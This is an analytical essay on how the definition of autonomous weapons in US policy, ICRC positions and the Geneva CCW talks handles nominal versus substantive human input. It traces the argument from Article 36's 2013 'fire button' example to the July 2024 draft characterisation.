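# Nominal and substantive human input in the definition of autonomous weapons

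## Why a definition of autonomous weapons has to say which human input counts

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. The US Navy has used one such weapon, Phalanx, since 1980. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects ships by searching for incoming missiles, tracking them and firing at them with no operator input during the engagement. Newer systems fly over land and look for vehicles or radars. States have met in Geneva since 2014 to discuss rules for autonomous weapons, and they have spent much of that time discussing which weapons the rules would cover.

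Much of the difficulty in defining autonomous weapons comes from the phrase "without human intervention". People design every such weapon, write its software and send it to a particular place at a particular time. If any human act counts as intervention, no weapon meets the definition. If none does, the definition covers a large part of what air forces already carry, because many guided missiles find their own way to the target with no human input after launch.

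The usual way to exclude the work of designers and programmers is to count only human intervention after activation. The US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, defines autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets "once activated" and without "further" intervention by an operator. Two cases remain difficult. First, a manufacturer could add a button that an operator has to press before each strike. Read literally, the definition would count this as human intervention even if the operator pressed the button every time without looking. Second, a guided missile receives no intervention after launch, so whether it is autonomous depends on whether it "selects" its target. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive classes such fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous because a human operator has already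 selected what they hit. The word "select" therefore makes a human act before activation relevant again.

A definition therefore has to distinguish between kinds of human input. Input is nominal when it leaves the machine to choose what to strike, as when a person describes a type of target or approves a strike without real judgement. "Substantive input" is a convenient label for input by which a person determines what the weapon strikes.

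### How a weapon matches a target

A weapon of this kind carries sensors, which may measure heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals. It also has a target profile, which is a general description of a type of target, such as the radar signature of a type of air-defence system or the shape and infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The weapon strikes when the sensor readings match the profile closely enough. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the laws of war, bases its definition on this mechanism. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, it concludes that users therefore do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger a strike, or precisely when and where. The disarmament group Article 36 (2024) likewise says that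 people make their decisions first and sensor processing then determines the exact object, time and place.

A weapon can be autonomous without artificial intelligence. The ICRC even counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, since whoever lays a mine does not know who will step on it. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, disagrees. He argues that a mine typically just reacts, without applying criteria to tell targets apart or choosing between them. This disagreement matters little in Geneva, where states regard an existing protocol as adequate for mines, but it shows how differently people read the word "select".

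Human input is easier to see in the case of the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition (a flying warhead that circles until it finds something to hit). Long before any mission, people decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, assemble a library of their signals and set how confident a match has to be. A crew then picks an area and launches the weapon, without needing to know where any radar is. After launch, the Harpy circles, searches for radar emissions, compares them with the library and dives on a match, all without further human input. It breaks off if the radar stops emitting. If there are several hostile radars in the area, no person has chosen which one it will hit.

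HARM, an American missile, also homes on radar emissions, but a crew normally fires it at one particular radar that they have already identified, and the seeker only improves its aim. Sari treats the Harpy as selecting its target and HARM as not doing so. The physics of the two weapons is much the same, but they differ in what people did before launch. Sari adds that a homing missile with the same hardware becomes more like the Harpy if a crew widens its settings so that the seeker may select any target of a given class within a search area.

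Some weapons are simpler than either, such as guided bombs that fly to fixed coordinates and cannot select anything. One can also imagine a weapon that does the whole job of a targeting staff. In NATO's procedure, political leaders approve the sets of targets that staff may consider, analysts locate and describe candidates, others check the intelligence, each candidate is reviewed to establish whether it is a lawful target, commanders rank what is left, and just before the strike a crew confirms that the target in front of them is the one on the list. A weapon like the Harpy takes over only the last part of this process. Sari doubts that any deployed weapon could do all of it at present, because it would lack the on-board computing power and access to wider intelligence.

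"A human selected the target" and "the machine selected the target" can both be partly true of the same strike. A definition based on selection therefore has to specify which step counts as selecting the target.

### Input before activation and input after it

Before activating a weapon, a person can describe a target or choose a specific one. "Any tank of this type in this valley" is a description, and the weapon then identifies which objects match it. "The tank beside the bridge" is a choice. A definition based only on whether a human "set the target" would treat these instructions alike. A column of tanks that a drone crew has been watching is harder to classify, because the crew has chosen the column but may leave the weapon to select a tank within it.

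After activation, the possible inputs are approval and veto. A weapon that needs approval does nothing until an operator acts, while one subject only to a veto goes ahead with the strike unless someone stops it in time. Vetoes are already common. The ICRC reports that almost all of today's autonomous weapons, including the guns and interceptors that protect ships and vehicles, have a human operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene. It still classes them as autonomous, which seems right because being able to stop a strike does not make the operator the person who chose its target.

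Human approval is a more difficult case. Read literally, the definition excludes a weapon that waits for a human "yes" before every strike, because it never acts without human intervention. Whether that "yes" amounts to a choice depends on facts that no definition can settle, such as what is on the operator's screen and how many seconds the operator has to look at it. The same difficulty affects the boundary between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems, which recommend targets to people but apply no force themselves. By the usual account, at least one human decision comes between these systems and any strike. If that decision is a formality, the software and the gun together work much like an autonomous weapon, though neither would count as one on its own.

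The popular terms "in", "on" and "out of" the loop blur the two kinds of input. They suggest someone at a console while the weapon is operating. In the American usage that the Congressional Research Service describes, "in the loop" means that the weapon engages only targets an operator has selected, so this category includes missiles that nobody can influence once they have left the aircraft. "On the loop" does mean that an operator supervises the weapon live and can halt an engagement, but a human need not have chosen the target.

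A Geneva draft of July 2024 had a sentence about nominal input after activation, while from September 2025 the clauses on human input dealt mainly with what people do before activation. Part of the reason may be that investigators can check afterwards whether an order named a particular target, but have little evidence of how closely an operator paid attention for a few seconds.

### Rules addressed to people

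The line between describing and choosing is not arbitrary, because a good deal in the law depends on it. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, has three main rules on attacks. Distinction requires the parties to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians, civilian objects, or fighters who are wounded or surrendering. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule of precautions requires attackers, among other things, to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful.

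These rules bind human beings. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions places some of the precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC also gives a more general reason, which is that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so the law can only work through what people decide and do. It also objects to saying that a weapon makes a "decision", since a human always makes the decision to launch. The states in Geneva readily agreed that the rules bind people, and their drafts provide that IHL imposes obligations on states, parties to conflict and individuals, "not on machines".

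The difficulty is that the rules concern particular objects and circumstances. Proportionality depends on who is near a specific launcher at the time of the attack, and verification also concerns a specific target. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter treatment of the same argument, Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information about a target, judging how reliable that information is, deciding whether the target is legally a military objective, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one the attacker classified. Sari points out that a person can know that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets without knowing whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van. A person who picks the target in advance can complete all four tasks before launch. With the Harpy, people complete only the legal classification,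 for a category of object, and the weapon does the other three tasks.

Circumstances can also change after a person picks a target in advance, since a school bus may pull up beside the bunker while the missile is in the air. The ICRC therefore claims only that the problems of autonomous weapons do not arise "to the same degree" with other weapons. But the missile crew had a particular bunker in mind and could look at what was around it, while the Harpy's crew has to judge every strike that might occur, against whatever might trigger it, anywhere in the area for as long as the weapon is active. The ICRC and Sari disagree about what follows from this, including whether a machine may carry out part of the verification. They agree that when an autonomous weapon is activated, nobody yet has the specific target in view, and that is a respectable legal reason for making the definition depend on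 who determined the target.

### The Geneva talks

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons that states consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate. It has separate protocols for particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons ran from 2014 to 2016, when the treaty's parties decided to set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The group is open to all parties to the treaty, as well as other states, international organisations and campaigners, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group calls its subject lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

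The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block a proposal, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Under this rule, the group ended its 2020 round without an agreed substantive report, and Human Rights Watch (2026), with two partner organisations, blamed years of stalemate largely on states that had used consensus to obstruct the talks. The rule also affects wording, because a phrase has to be acceptable both to governments that want a ban and to governments that make the weapons. A phrase that each side can read in its own way is therefore easier to agree on than a clear one.

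In 2023 the parties told the group to formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without settling whether it would be a treaty. The Chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, collected the provisional results in a "rolling text" and revised it after each round of talks. No part of it counted as agreed until the whole text was agreed. Its opening paragraph describes the weapons at issue, and the group calls this a "characterisation", which commits states to less than a "definition" would. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, as its Chair later told a United Nations preparatory committee. In November the treaty's review conference gave the group two more years to develop an instrument whose legal nature is still open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

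### Covered does not mean banned

The drafts have two tiers. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025, the first tier prohibits the use of some autonomous weapons altogether, including those that are inherently indiscriminate and those whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. The second tier permits all others under conditions. States should keep them under a responsible chain of command and limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should also ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without a human, and that someone can deactivate it in time or it can disable itself. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the draft report of July 2026 kept this arrangement.

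The characterisation therefore only determines which weapons the two tiers apply to. A ship's gun like Phalanx can fall under it and still be lawful, provided that the navy can foresee and limit what the gun will do. Sari observes that the design would be incoherent if every weapon within the characterisation were unlawful. A weapon outside it still has to comply with all of IHL.

Governments nevertheless argue about the boundary as if a ban depended on it. At the March 2026 session, some delegations complained that the wording was broad enough to cover fire-and-forget and homing missiles that armies can use lawfully. If included, these missiles would be subject to expectations about testing, training and limits on use, and to any stricter rule in a later treaty. Such a rule is a realistic possibility, since the ICRC wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Stop Killer Robots,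 a coalition of campaign groups, wants a wide characterisation because states can only work out prohibitions and duties for weapons that are under discussion.

Nominal input also matters because the requirement for human judgement and control is in the second tier, which applies only to weapons that the characterisation covers. If a token approval were enough to exclude a weapon from the characterisation, weapons with only nominal human involvement would be exempt from that requirement.

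## 2013 to 2023: early arguments that token human approval is not control

The word "nominal" reached a Geneva draft only in July 2024, but campaigners had been making the argument behind it since 2013, at first in reply to the British government. In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a defence minister, promised the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems would "always be under human control". The Ministry of Defence's own doctrine was less clear. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) recounts that in 2011 the ministry had imagined an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who authorises the attack. The ministry added that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be lawful if the controlling system properly assessed the legal principles. Lord Astor's promise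 is consistent with this doctrine only if "human control" means very little.

Article 36 replied that some human will always set some parameters of a weapon's mission, and that this alone is clearly not sufficient control. If it were, every weapon would count as being under human control. Ministers were relying on this kind of input in June 2013, when one told the House of Commons that a few defensive systems could run in automatic mode, but that a person always had a part in setting the parameters (debate record in Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013).

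Article 36 wanted the people responsible for an attack to have adequate information about the target area, the likely effects and why a person or system suggested a particular object as a target. It also wanted an operator to have to take a positive action to start the attack, and the people who assess the information and carry out the attack to be accountable for the outcome. An approval button meets only the requirement for a positive action.

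### The fire button

The "fire button" example appeared in November 2013 in Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for delegates to the CCW. The memorandum begins with a weapon that no government would defend, one that roams at will and kills people without reporting back, and then turns to a person who is nominally present. Article 36 argued that having someone "in", "on" or "touching" the loop does not ensure meaningful control if that person simply "pressed a 'fire button' every time a light came on" and had no other information. Article 36 (2014) repeated the sentence for the first Geneva expert meeting and added that control must be "meaningful not formulaic".

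Two years later, Article 36 (2016) presented a better-known version for the April 2016 meeting. It described a human pressing the button "in response to indications from a computer, without cognitive clarity or awareness", and said this was not human control "in a substantive sense".

The two versions are worded similarly but test different things. In the 2013 version, the problem is that the operator has only a light to go on, which an inspector could check by looking at the console. The 2016 version concerns the operator's state of mind, so it also covers someone who has a good video feed and ignores it. It describes token approval more completely but would be much harder to apply, because an investigator would need evidence of what the operator was thinking.

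In its early work, Article 36 also considered what people do before launch. Its main example was the sensor-fused weapon, which a commander fires over a chosen area and which strikes the first object to match a stored description, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. The sensors and software determine the final target, and a tractor, a lorry or a school bus might also match. Article 36 still held that if the area is small and fixed and the search is short, the commander should be able to know what else is there and judge the risk to civilians. On this view, describing a target can be part of real control when the surrounding limits are tight enough, though there is no single point at which it stops being so.

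The 2014 paper gives Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile, as an example of a weapon whose targeting limits proved too loose. Its radar seeker compares what it detects with a stored target signature, and a crew can program it to accept targets only inside a designated box. These limits were insufficient in Afghanistan, where the rules of engagement required a human to monitor each engagement until impact. This requirement led to additional mechanisms for human oversight of the final choice of target.

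Human input could also become nominal even when operators were attentive. Article 36 always called for control over "individual attacks", since the law requires commanders to make their judgements attack by attack. An attack may include several targets. But if armed forces stretch the concept of an attack to cover a wide area and many hours, one careful and well-informed approval could authorise dozens of strikes on objects that nobody has considered. In 2016 Article 36 warned that this endangered the structure of the law, and argued that a machine must not move from one attack to the next without a new human legal judgement. It did not define the boundaries of a single attack.

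### Objections to "meaningful human control"

The Italian academics Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini credit Article 36 with putting meaningful human control at the centre of the debate. By the time they wrote *Filling the Empty Box*, people with very different opinions were using the phrase, partly because of its vagueness, which was also the usual complaint about it. Article 36 answered that "meaningful" only marks a threshold for states to define, and that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would leave the same question open. This is a fair reply, but it means a government could accept the phrase without taking a position on whether pressing a button counts as control. Britain later chose its own adjective. According to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*, an annex to a policy paper that accompanied Britain's defence AI strategy called systems unacceptable if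 they identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement".

A deeper objection is that the software already contains human input. *Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the ICRC's blog, points out that people write the programs that control such weapons and define the decision processes in them. If so, a weapon that follows its program is carrying out a human decision. Article 36 seems to have found this idea partly persuasive. In November 2013 it asked how far programming can "operate as a form of" human control, and by May 2014 it was asking only how far programming can "augment or enable" such control. In 2016 it answered that the law requires a judgement about a specific objective in the circumstances at the time. A programmer working years earlier cannot make that judgement, however good the program is. This rebuts the claim that programming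 is enough, but programming could still be a large part of a human decision that someone completes later.

In 2016, Article 36 also proposed defining lethal autonomous weapons as systems that have elements of autonomy and lack the necessary human control. This would have settled the problem of nominal input, because adding a button for token human approval would never take a weapon outside the definition. But it would also have made the definition depend on the standard of control, which states could not agree on, and would have made "autonomous weapon" a name for weapons already judged unacceptable. The later Geneva drafts kept the definition separate from the standard of control.

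### The ICRC: from functions to the unchosen target

The ICRC first raised concerns in public in 2011, and its reports over the following years focused on the machine's "critical functions", which Human Rights Watch (2016) described as the selection and engagement of targets. The phrase was useful because it excluded most of what people call autonomy. An aircraft that takes off, navigates and lands by itself raises no question about targets if a person decides what it hits.

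A list of functions, however, does not describe what the human does, and the ICRC gradually added such a description. In August 2019 it told the Geneva group, in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, that the consequences of using these weapons are unpredictable because the user is uncertain about the specific target and the time and place of the attack. By 12 May 2021, when it published its formal position, the ICRC had made this uncertainty part of its explanation of the weapons.

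ICRC (2021) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. Because a match with a target profile triggers the strike, the ICRC says, the user "does not choose, or even know" the specific target, or the precise timing or location. It also describes them more simply as weapons that fire themselves. The ICRC uses one question to distinguish an autonomous weapon from any other, which is whether a person chooses the specific target.

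Programming a profile, picking a search area and pressing "launch" are all human acts, but none of them is enough to make the answer to that question yes. The question also matters to the argument, often made by supporters of autonomous weapons, that machines may comply with the law better than humans do. The ICRC replies that, because people are the ones who have to comply, the comparison should be between people attacking targets they have chosen and people using weapons against targets they have not specifically chosen. It thinks the second group faces all the difficulties of the first in a worse form.

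A user can know the target without having chosen it, and the ICRC's wording does not quite deal with this case. The ICRC reports that remote-controlled sentry guns at certain borders and military bases select human targets autonomously but that, as far as it knows, a user still has to authorise the use of force. It lists the guns among systems that could become autonomous weapons, so it evidently regards the authorisation as keeping them outside the definition for now. That fits the definition's opening sentence, because the guns do not apply force without human intervention. It is less clear whether the user chooses the target, because the user knows which person the gun has selected but has perhaps only agreed to that selection.

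The ICRC warns that a software upgrade, or even just a change of doctrine, could turn such a system into an autonomous weapon. Arguably, the practical result would be much the same without either change if the user fell into the habit of authorising every target. The ICRC's 2021 position has no test for when that has happened.

### Three conditions for supervision

The ICRC's 2019 paper comes closer to such a test. It drew on a June 2018 meeting with independent experts in autonomy, AI and robotics who had experience of civilian systems such as industrial robots, autopilots and self-driving cars. The ICRC concluded that "on the loop" supervision, where a machine acts by itself while a human watches, amounts to control only if the operator has situational awareness, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for taking back control or switching the system off. Each of these requirements can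 also serve as a test of nominal input, although the paper does not present them that way.

The operator with the light fails the condition of situational awareness. A useful test of this condition is whether the operator could ever have grounds to disagree with the machine. If a heat-seeking weapon mistakes a school bus for an armoured vehicle and the screen shows only "vehicle, match confirmed", the operator can only repeat the machine's conclusion. A camera image of the bus would give the operator a reason to refuse. The amount of data on the screen matters less than whether any of it is independent of the classification the operator is supposed to check.

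Time is easier to measure, because the interval between prompt and strike can be compared with how long the necessary checks take. An operator who faces sixty prompts in an hour has at most a minute for each. If it takes five minutes to look at the surroundings and consider who might be nearby, the approvals are nominal however conscientious the operator is. No single minimum applies to every case, and a warship's crew that has been watching the same airspace all morning may need only a few seconds to confirm that an object closing on the ship at high speed is not an airliner.

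The mechanism for human intervention, which the ICRC takes to be a communication link or physical controls, matters most for a weapon subject only to a veto. The ICRC observed in 2021 that an enemy can jam, cut or hack communication links. The test is therefore what the weapon does when it receives no signal. A weapon that needs approval does not fire, but one that needs only the absence of a veto carries on, and the operator's supposed power to stop it is gone when it might be needed.

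The ICRC did not claim that meeting all three conditions was enough. It called supervision and the ability to intervene and deactivate "absolute minimum requirements", and twice said that they were no panacea. Its reasons included automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement, and the "moral buffer", the sense of distance from a decision that a machine seems to have made. Both can affect an operator who has a clear picture of the situation, plenty of time and a working switch, though experiments are needed to show how strongly.

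Failure on any of the three conditions is good evidence that the human input was nominal, but meeting all three shows only that the operator had a real opportunity to stop the strike, not that the operator chose its target. The conditions are also of little use for a weapon like the Harpy, where people make the important decisions before launch.

### The American directive

The US Defense Department had already written a version of the distinction into its administrative rules. It issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, before any of Article 36's papers on the fire button. The current text, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. Its "select and engage" definition of an autonomous weapon expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. An operator's power to veto therefore doesn't affect whether a weapon counts as autonomous, which is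 also the ICRC's view.

The 2023 version of the directive dropped the word "human" in places. The 2012 definition of an unintended engagement, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, refers to "human operators", while the 2023 definition refers to "commanders or operators". The change is less worrying than it looks because, as Sari notes, the directive defines an operator as a person.

A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, is intended to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. By January 2023, the department had specified in its glossary that a particular flight of aircraft or formation of tanks counts as such a group, but a general class of targets or a specific type, such as one model of tank, does not. An operator who only describes a kind of target has therefore not selected a target group.

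The category is still wide. A semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize the selected ones and decide when to fire, provided that the operator keeps control over target selection. It may also lock on after launch, as long as its users rely on tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the targets they selected. Such a missile may therefore hit something no one selected, such as a vehicle that unexpectedly drives into the seeker's view, and still count as semi-autonomous.

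The American and ICRC approaches can classify the same sensor-fused weapon differently. The ICRC lists certain sensor-fused munitions among autonomous weapons already in use. Under the American directive, the same munition would appear to be semi-autonomous if a crew fired it at one particular formation of tanks, because a formation is a specific target group, even though the sensors determine which tank it strikes. It would be autonomous if the crew fired it at a valley in the hope of finding tanks. The ICRC asks about "the specific target(s)", which leaves unclear whether choosing the formation would be enough.

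The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend ships or bases with people on them against incoming missiles and similar attacks on materiel targets. A developer could therefore avoid senior review by adding an approval step. The directive partly limits this by requiring review of weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, unless their autonomous use is otherwise exempt. Adding an approval step that users are meant to switch off therefore does not avoid review. But the definition of semi-autonomous does not require the operator to think before approving.

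The department covers the quality of human involvement in a separate rule, which requires both kinds of weapon to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The glossary does not define this phrase, but the directive requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, with transparent feedback on the state of the system and clear procedures for turning its functions on and off. Operators of supervised autonomous weapons must also be able to end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. This resembles the ICRC's requirements of time and a working mechanism. However, feedback on the state of the system is weaker than situational awareness, because an operator can know that a weapon is working perfectly without knowing anything about the people near its target.

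The directive is now under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026 gave the Secretary of War (the defence secretary) 90 days to update it and required a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The deadline was 3 September, and news coverage up to early December had not reported a new text, although the department may have issued one quietly. While the update was pending, an article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argued that the definitions needed tightening more than replacing, because people routinely confuse the semi-autonomous and operator-supervised categories.

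### In the loop, on the loop

The loop terms add to that confusion because officials use them constantly and in more than one sense, although the directive's definitions do not include them. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The new text describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a human initiates actions, and describes future systems in which AI would initiate them while humans monitor. The term refers here to who starts an action, rather than to who selected the target, as in the usage that the Congressional Research Service describes. Those can be different people, or a person and a machine.

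Neither usage describes the quality of the human's input. An operator who studies a rocket launcher for twenty minutes before choosing it as a target is in the loop, but so is Article 36's operator with the light, under the usage in the revised doctrine. Being "in" the loop is also not reliably better than being "on" it. Someone who supervises a slow weapon over an empty stretch of sea, with a clear radar picture and a working abort switch, may exercise more judgement than someone who has to approve a strike every minute based on a label.

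A Pentagon official asked about the revised doctrine told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This may well be accurate, but it could be accurate even if the operator had never refused a target. It also leaves open what the person sees, how long they have to decide and which decisions the department regards as critical.

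## 2024: the draft sentence on nominal human input after activation

In the rolling text of 26 July 2024, the Chair, Robert in den Bosch, tried to address token approval in the characterisation itself. The first sentence, much like the American directive, covered weapons that can "select and engage a target" after activation "without further intervention by a human operator". The second added weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation", "thus operating without context-appropriate human involvement and judgement". The third excluded systems that are not weapons, as well as remote-controlled and manually guided munitions, mines and unexploded ordnance. States debated all three sentences at the August session, and *Chair's summary* (In den Bosch, 2024) reproduced them afterwards.

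Like the American definition, the first sentence already covered weapons whose strikes an operator can only veto. The second sentence addressed weapons that wait for someone to press a button before each strike. Pressing the button is literally a further intervention, but under the second sentence it would no longer be enough to keep a weapon outside the characterisation.

### What the sentence would have covered

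The draft did not define "nominal", and the two halves of the sentence called for different kinds of evidence. The first half concerned what a weapon requires, which can be determined by examining its design. A gun that needs a single click and displays only "target confirmed" requires only nominal input, even if a conscientious operator spends ten minutes checking other sources before clicking. The second half concerned how the weapon operates, which depends on the people using it. If the gun's software requires the operator to complete a two-minute checklist, and crews learn to tick every box without reading the items, the gun requires more than nominal input but still operates without human judgement.

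This matters for legal reviews, which states would carry out under the same draft. Before a weapon enters service, a reviewer can assess its controls but can only guess how crews will use them when tired.

The word "thus" implied that a lack of judgement follows from nominal input after activation, which is not always true. A commander may spend a day choosing one particular warship and studying what is near it, then launch a missile that requires a routine confirmation on the way. The input after activation is nominal, but a person has chosen the target. Without the confirmation step, the first sentence would probably not have covered the missile, because it does not select its target, and it would be odd if adding that step meant the missile was covered. The sensible reading is that the second sentence applied only to weapons that select their own targets, but the draft did not say so.

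The standard at the end of the sentence was a larger problem. Britain had already used "context-appropriate human involvement" to describe what an acceptable weapon must have, but states had not agreed on what this required, and still had not in 2025. That year, in den Bosch asked in *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a briefing to UN consultations in New York, whether an operator who takes a device out of its box before use has intervened. "Probably not," he answered, "but where exactly do we draw the line". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, he also asked delegations whether people could exercise context-appropriate judgement and control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target. If they can, nominal input after activation does not show that judgement was missing.

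Because the definition depended on this standard, two governments could agree on every fact about a gun and still disagree about whether it was an autonomous weapon. One government could also classify the same gun differently depending on where it was used. Five seconds to approve a shot may allow appropriate judgement when the target is a missile over empty sea, but is unlikely to when the target is a vehicle in a town. States, however, usually want to classify a weapon before they decide where to send it.

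The sentence also had an awkward and probably unintended effect on the draft's ban on LAWS "that operate without appropriate control or human judgement". Any weapon that the second sentence brought into the characterisation was, by that sentence's terms, operating without context-appropriate judgement, so it would have been very hard to argue that the weapon escaped the ban. A ship's gun that fires with no human input at all could fall under the first sentence and still be lawful, but adding a token approval step could bring it under the second sentence and make it unlawful almost by definition.

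The second sentence also conflicted with the third. If software on a border tower gun picks out people and a distant operator clicks to fire, the gun is remotely controlled in an ordinary sense. The third sentence excludes it if its rounds count as "remote controlled munitions", but the second includes it if the click is nominal. The draft had no rule for which sentence took precedence.

### Where the wording came from

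The earliest documented use of the phrase is in a working paper that the State of Palestine submitted to the Geneva group in 2023. Its executive summary defines autonomous weapons as systems that, once a human user activates them, process sensor data to select and engage targets without human intervention. The next paragraph opens with "nominal human input after the system's activation". The July draft covered both subjects in the same order and in nearly the same words.

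Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists the paper as a proposal for a "normative and operational framework". Article 36's *Constructive conversations in the CCW provide a foundation for productive work elsewhere* (2023) dates it to the March 2023 session and praises it as thoughtful, so delegates had more than a year to consider it. Palestine was also one of 14 states behind a draft protocol that year, as was Panama, which later protested the removal of the nominal wording.

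This evidence makes the Palestinian paper a plausible source for the July sentence, but does not prove it. In den Bosch credited no one with the sentence. He described the whole rolling text as a synthesis of many proposals, built on the March 2024 session, written replies to his questions and the consultations that followed. The British-sounding wording in the second half of the sentence does not prove a British source either, because "context-appropriate" had been in use for two years.

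The ICRC is another candidate, since it had made a similar point in March 2024. Its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) proposed a definition covering weapons designed to select and engage targets "without the need for human intervention after activation". It added that human intervention should not include "human inputs or actions that do not materially affect the autonomous functions" of selecting or engaging targets.

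This test differs from the one in the July draft because it concerns an input's effect on the machine, not the quality of anyone's judgement. It is unclear how the test applies to a fire button. The weapon will not fire until someone presses the button, so the press could count as material input, which would mean the weapon is not autonomous. But the weapon finds, classifies and aims at its target in the same way whoever is at the button, so one could also argue that the press does not materially affect those functions. The ICRC presumably meant the second reading, since otherwise the exclusion would be of little use against token approval. However, that reading may exclude too much human input, because an attentive operator who agrees with the machine does not change how it works either.

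In October 2025 the ICRC repeated its explanation of "without human intervention", including the part about sensors and target profiles, but left out the exclusion of immaterial inputs. It submitted other drafting proposals to the Geneva group in 2026.

The word "nominal" had also come up at the March 2024 session. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2024), a foundation that trains diplomats and officers, warned the group about "nominal human control". It argued that people defer more to machines as the machines become more autonomous, so oversight could legitimise a weapon without working as a safeguard. It wanted any future instrument to give a clear account of human control, under which a person would have the understanding and capacity to question the system's suggestions. That would have addressed the problem in the rules about control, where some states later wanted it, rather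 than in the definition. In *Future generations must be protected* (2024), its statement to the same session, the ICRC encouraged the group to draw on language that states had already submitted in working papers.

States were still divided about whether they needed a definition. After the March session, Robert in den Bosch reported in *GGE LAWS Briefing UN Disarmament Commission* that some delegations insisted on a precise definition, some would accept a general characterisation, and others thought the group could discuss prohibitions without either. He arranged informal consultations for May and June.

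Laura Varella follows the talks for Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. Varella's *Report of the Informal Consultation with Observers to the CCW* (2024) describes the 6 June meeting, where in den Bosch presented two formulations that states had discussed in May. The first, which had more support, referred to a weapons system that "can select and engage a target without human intervention". The second referred to a "fully autonomous unmanned technical means" that carries out missions "without any involvement of the operator". Article 36, the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots supported the first, and the ICRC objected that "fully autonomous" would leave only a small class of weapons to regulate.

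The first formulation left open what counts as intervention. The second would have made token approval decisive, since a single click is some involvement. Neither mentioned nominal input, so the sentence about it entered the characterisation in the seven weeks between that meeting and 26 July. In den Bosch held one more consultation with states in that period, on 7 June.

### Support and objections in August

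Before the August session, Article 36 circulated *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) to help delegations prepare. The organization welcomed the sentence as a way to prevent "bad-faith interpretations" and loopholes. It added that states must not permit any weapon that lacks meaningful human control, whatever its classification, and predicted that states would weaken the draft during the week. Stop Killer Robots (2024) also considered the nominal wording one of the useful parts of the text.

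According to in den Bosch, some states made the same case in the meeting, arguing that without the sentence a minimal human action after activation could exempt a weapon from the characterisation, and so from the rules. On the other side, he recorded delegations' points that "nominal human input" was open to different interpretations and that the group could discuss it elsewhere in the text, perhaps with the application of IHL or among the prohibitions and regulations.

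The charge of vagueness was accurate but selectively applied, since "appropriate control" was no more precise and stayed in the section on prohibitions throughout the July draft. Vagueness is a more serious problem in a definition, though, because it can leave a state unsure whether any of the duties apply to a weapon, not just what they require.

The argument for moving the phrase was better in one respect, because the sentence mixed the description of a weapon with a judgement about its use. A rule could have dealt with inadequate approval without making the gun's classification depend on its crew. But the rules applied only to LAWS, so they would not have covered a weapon that token approval kept outside the characterisation. The move could have worked only if states had written a duty covering all weapons with automated targeting, or at least all those that require approval. The July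 draft did include two general statements about human judgement and control over "weapon systems", but these were preliminary considerations and imposed no specific duty.

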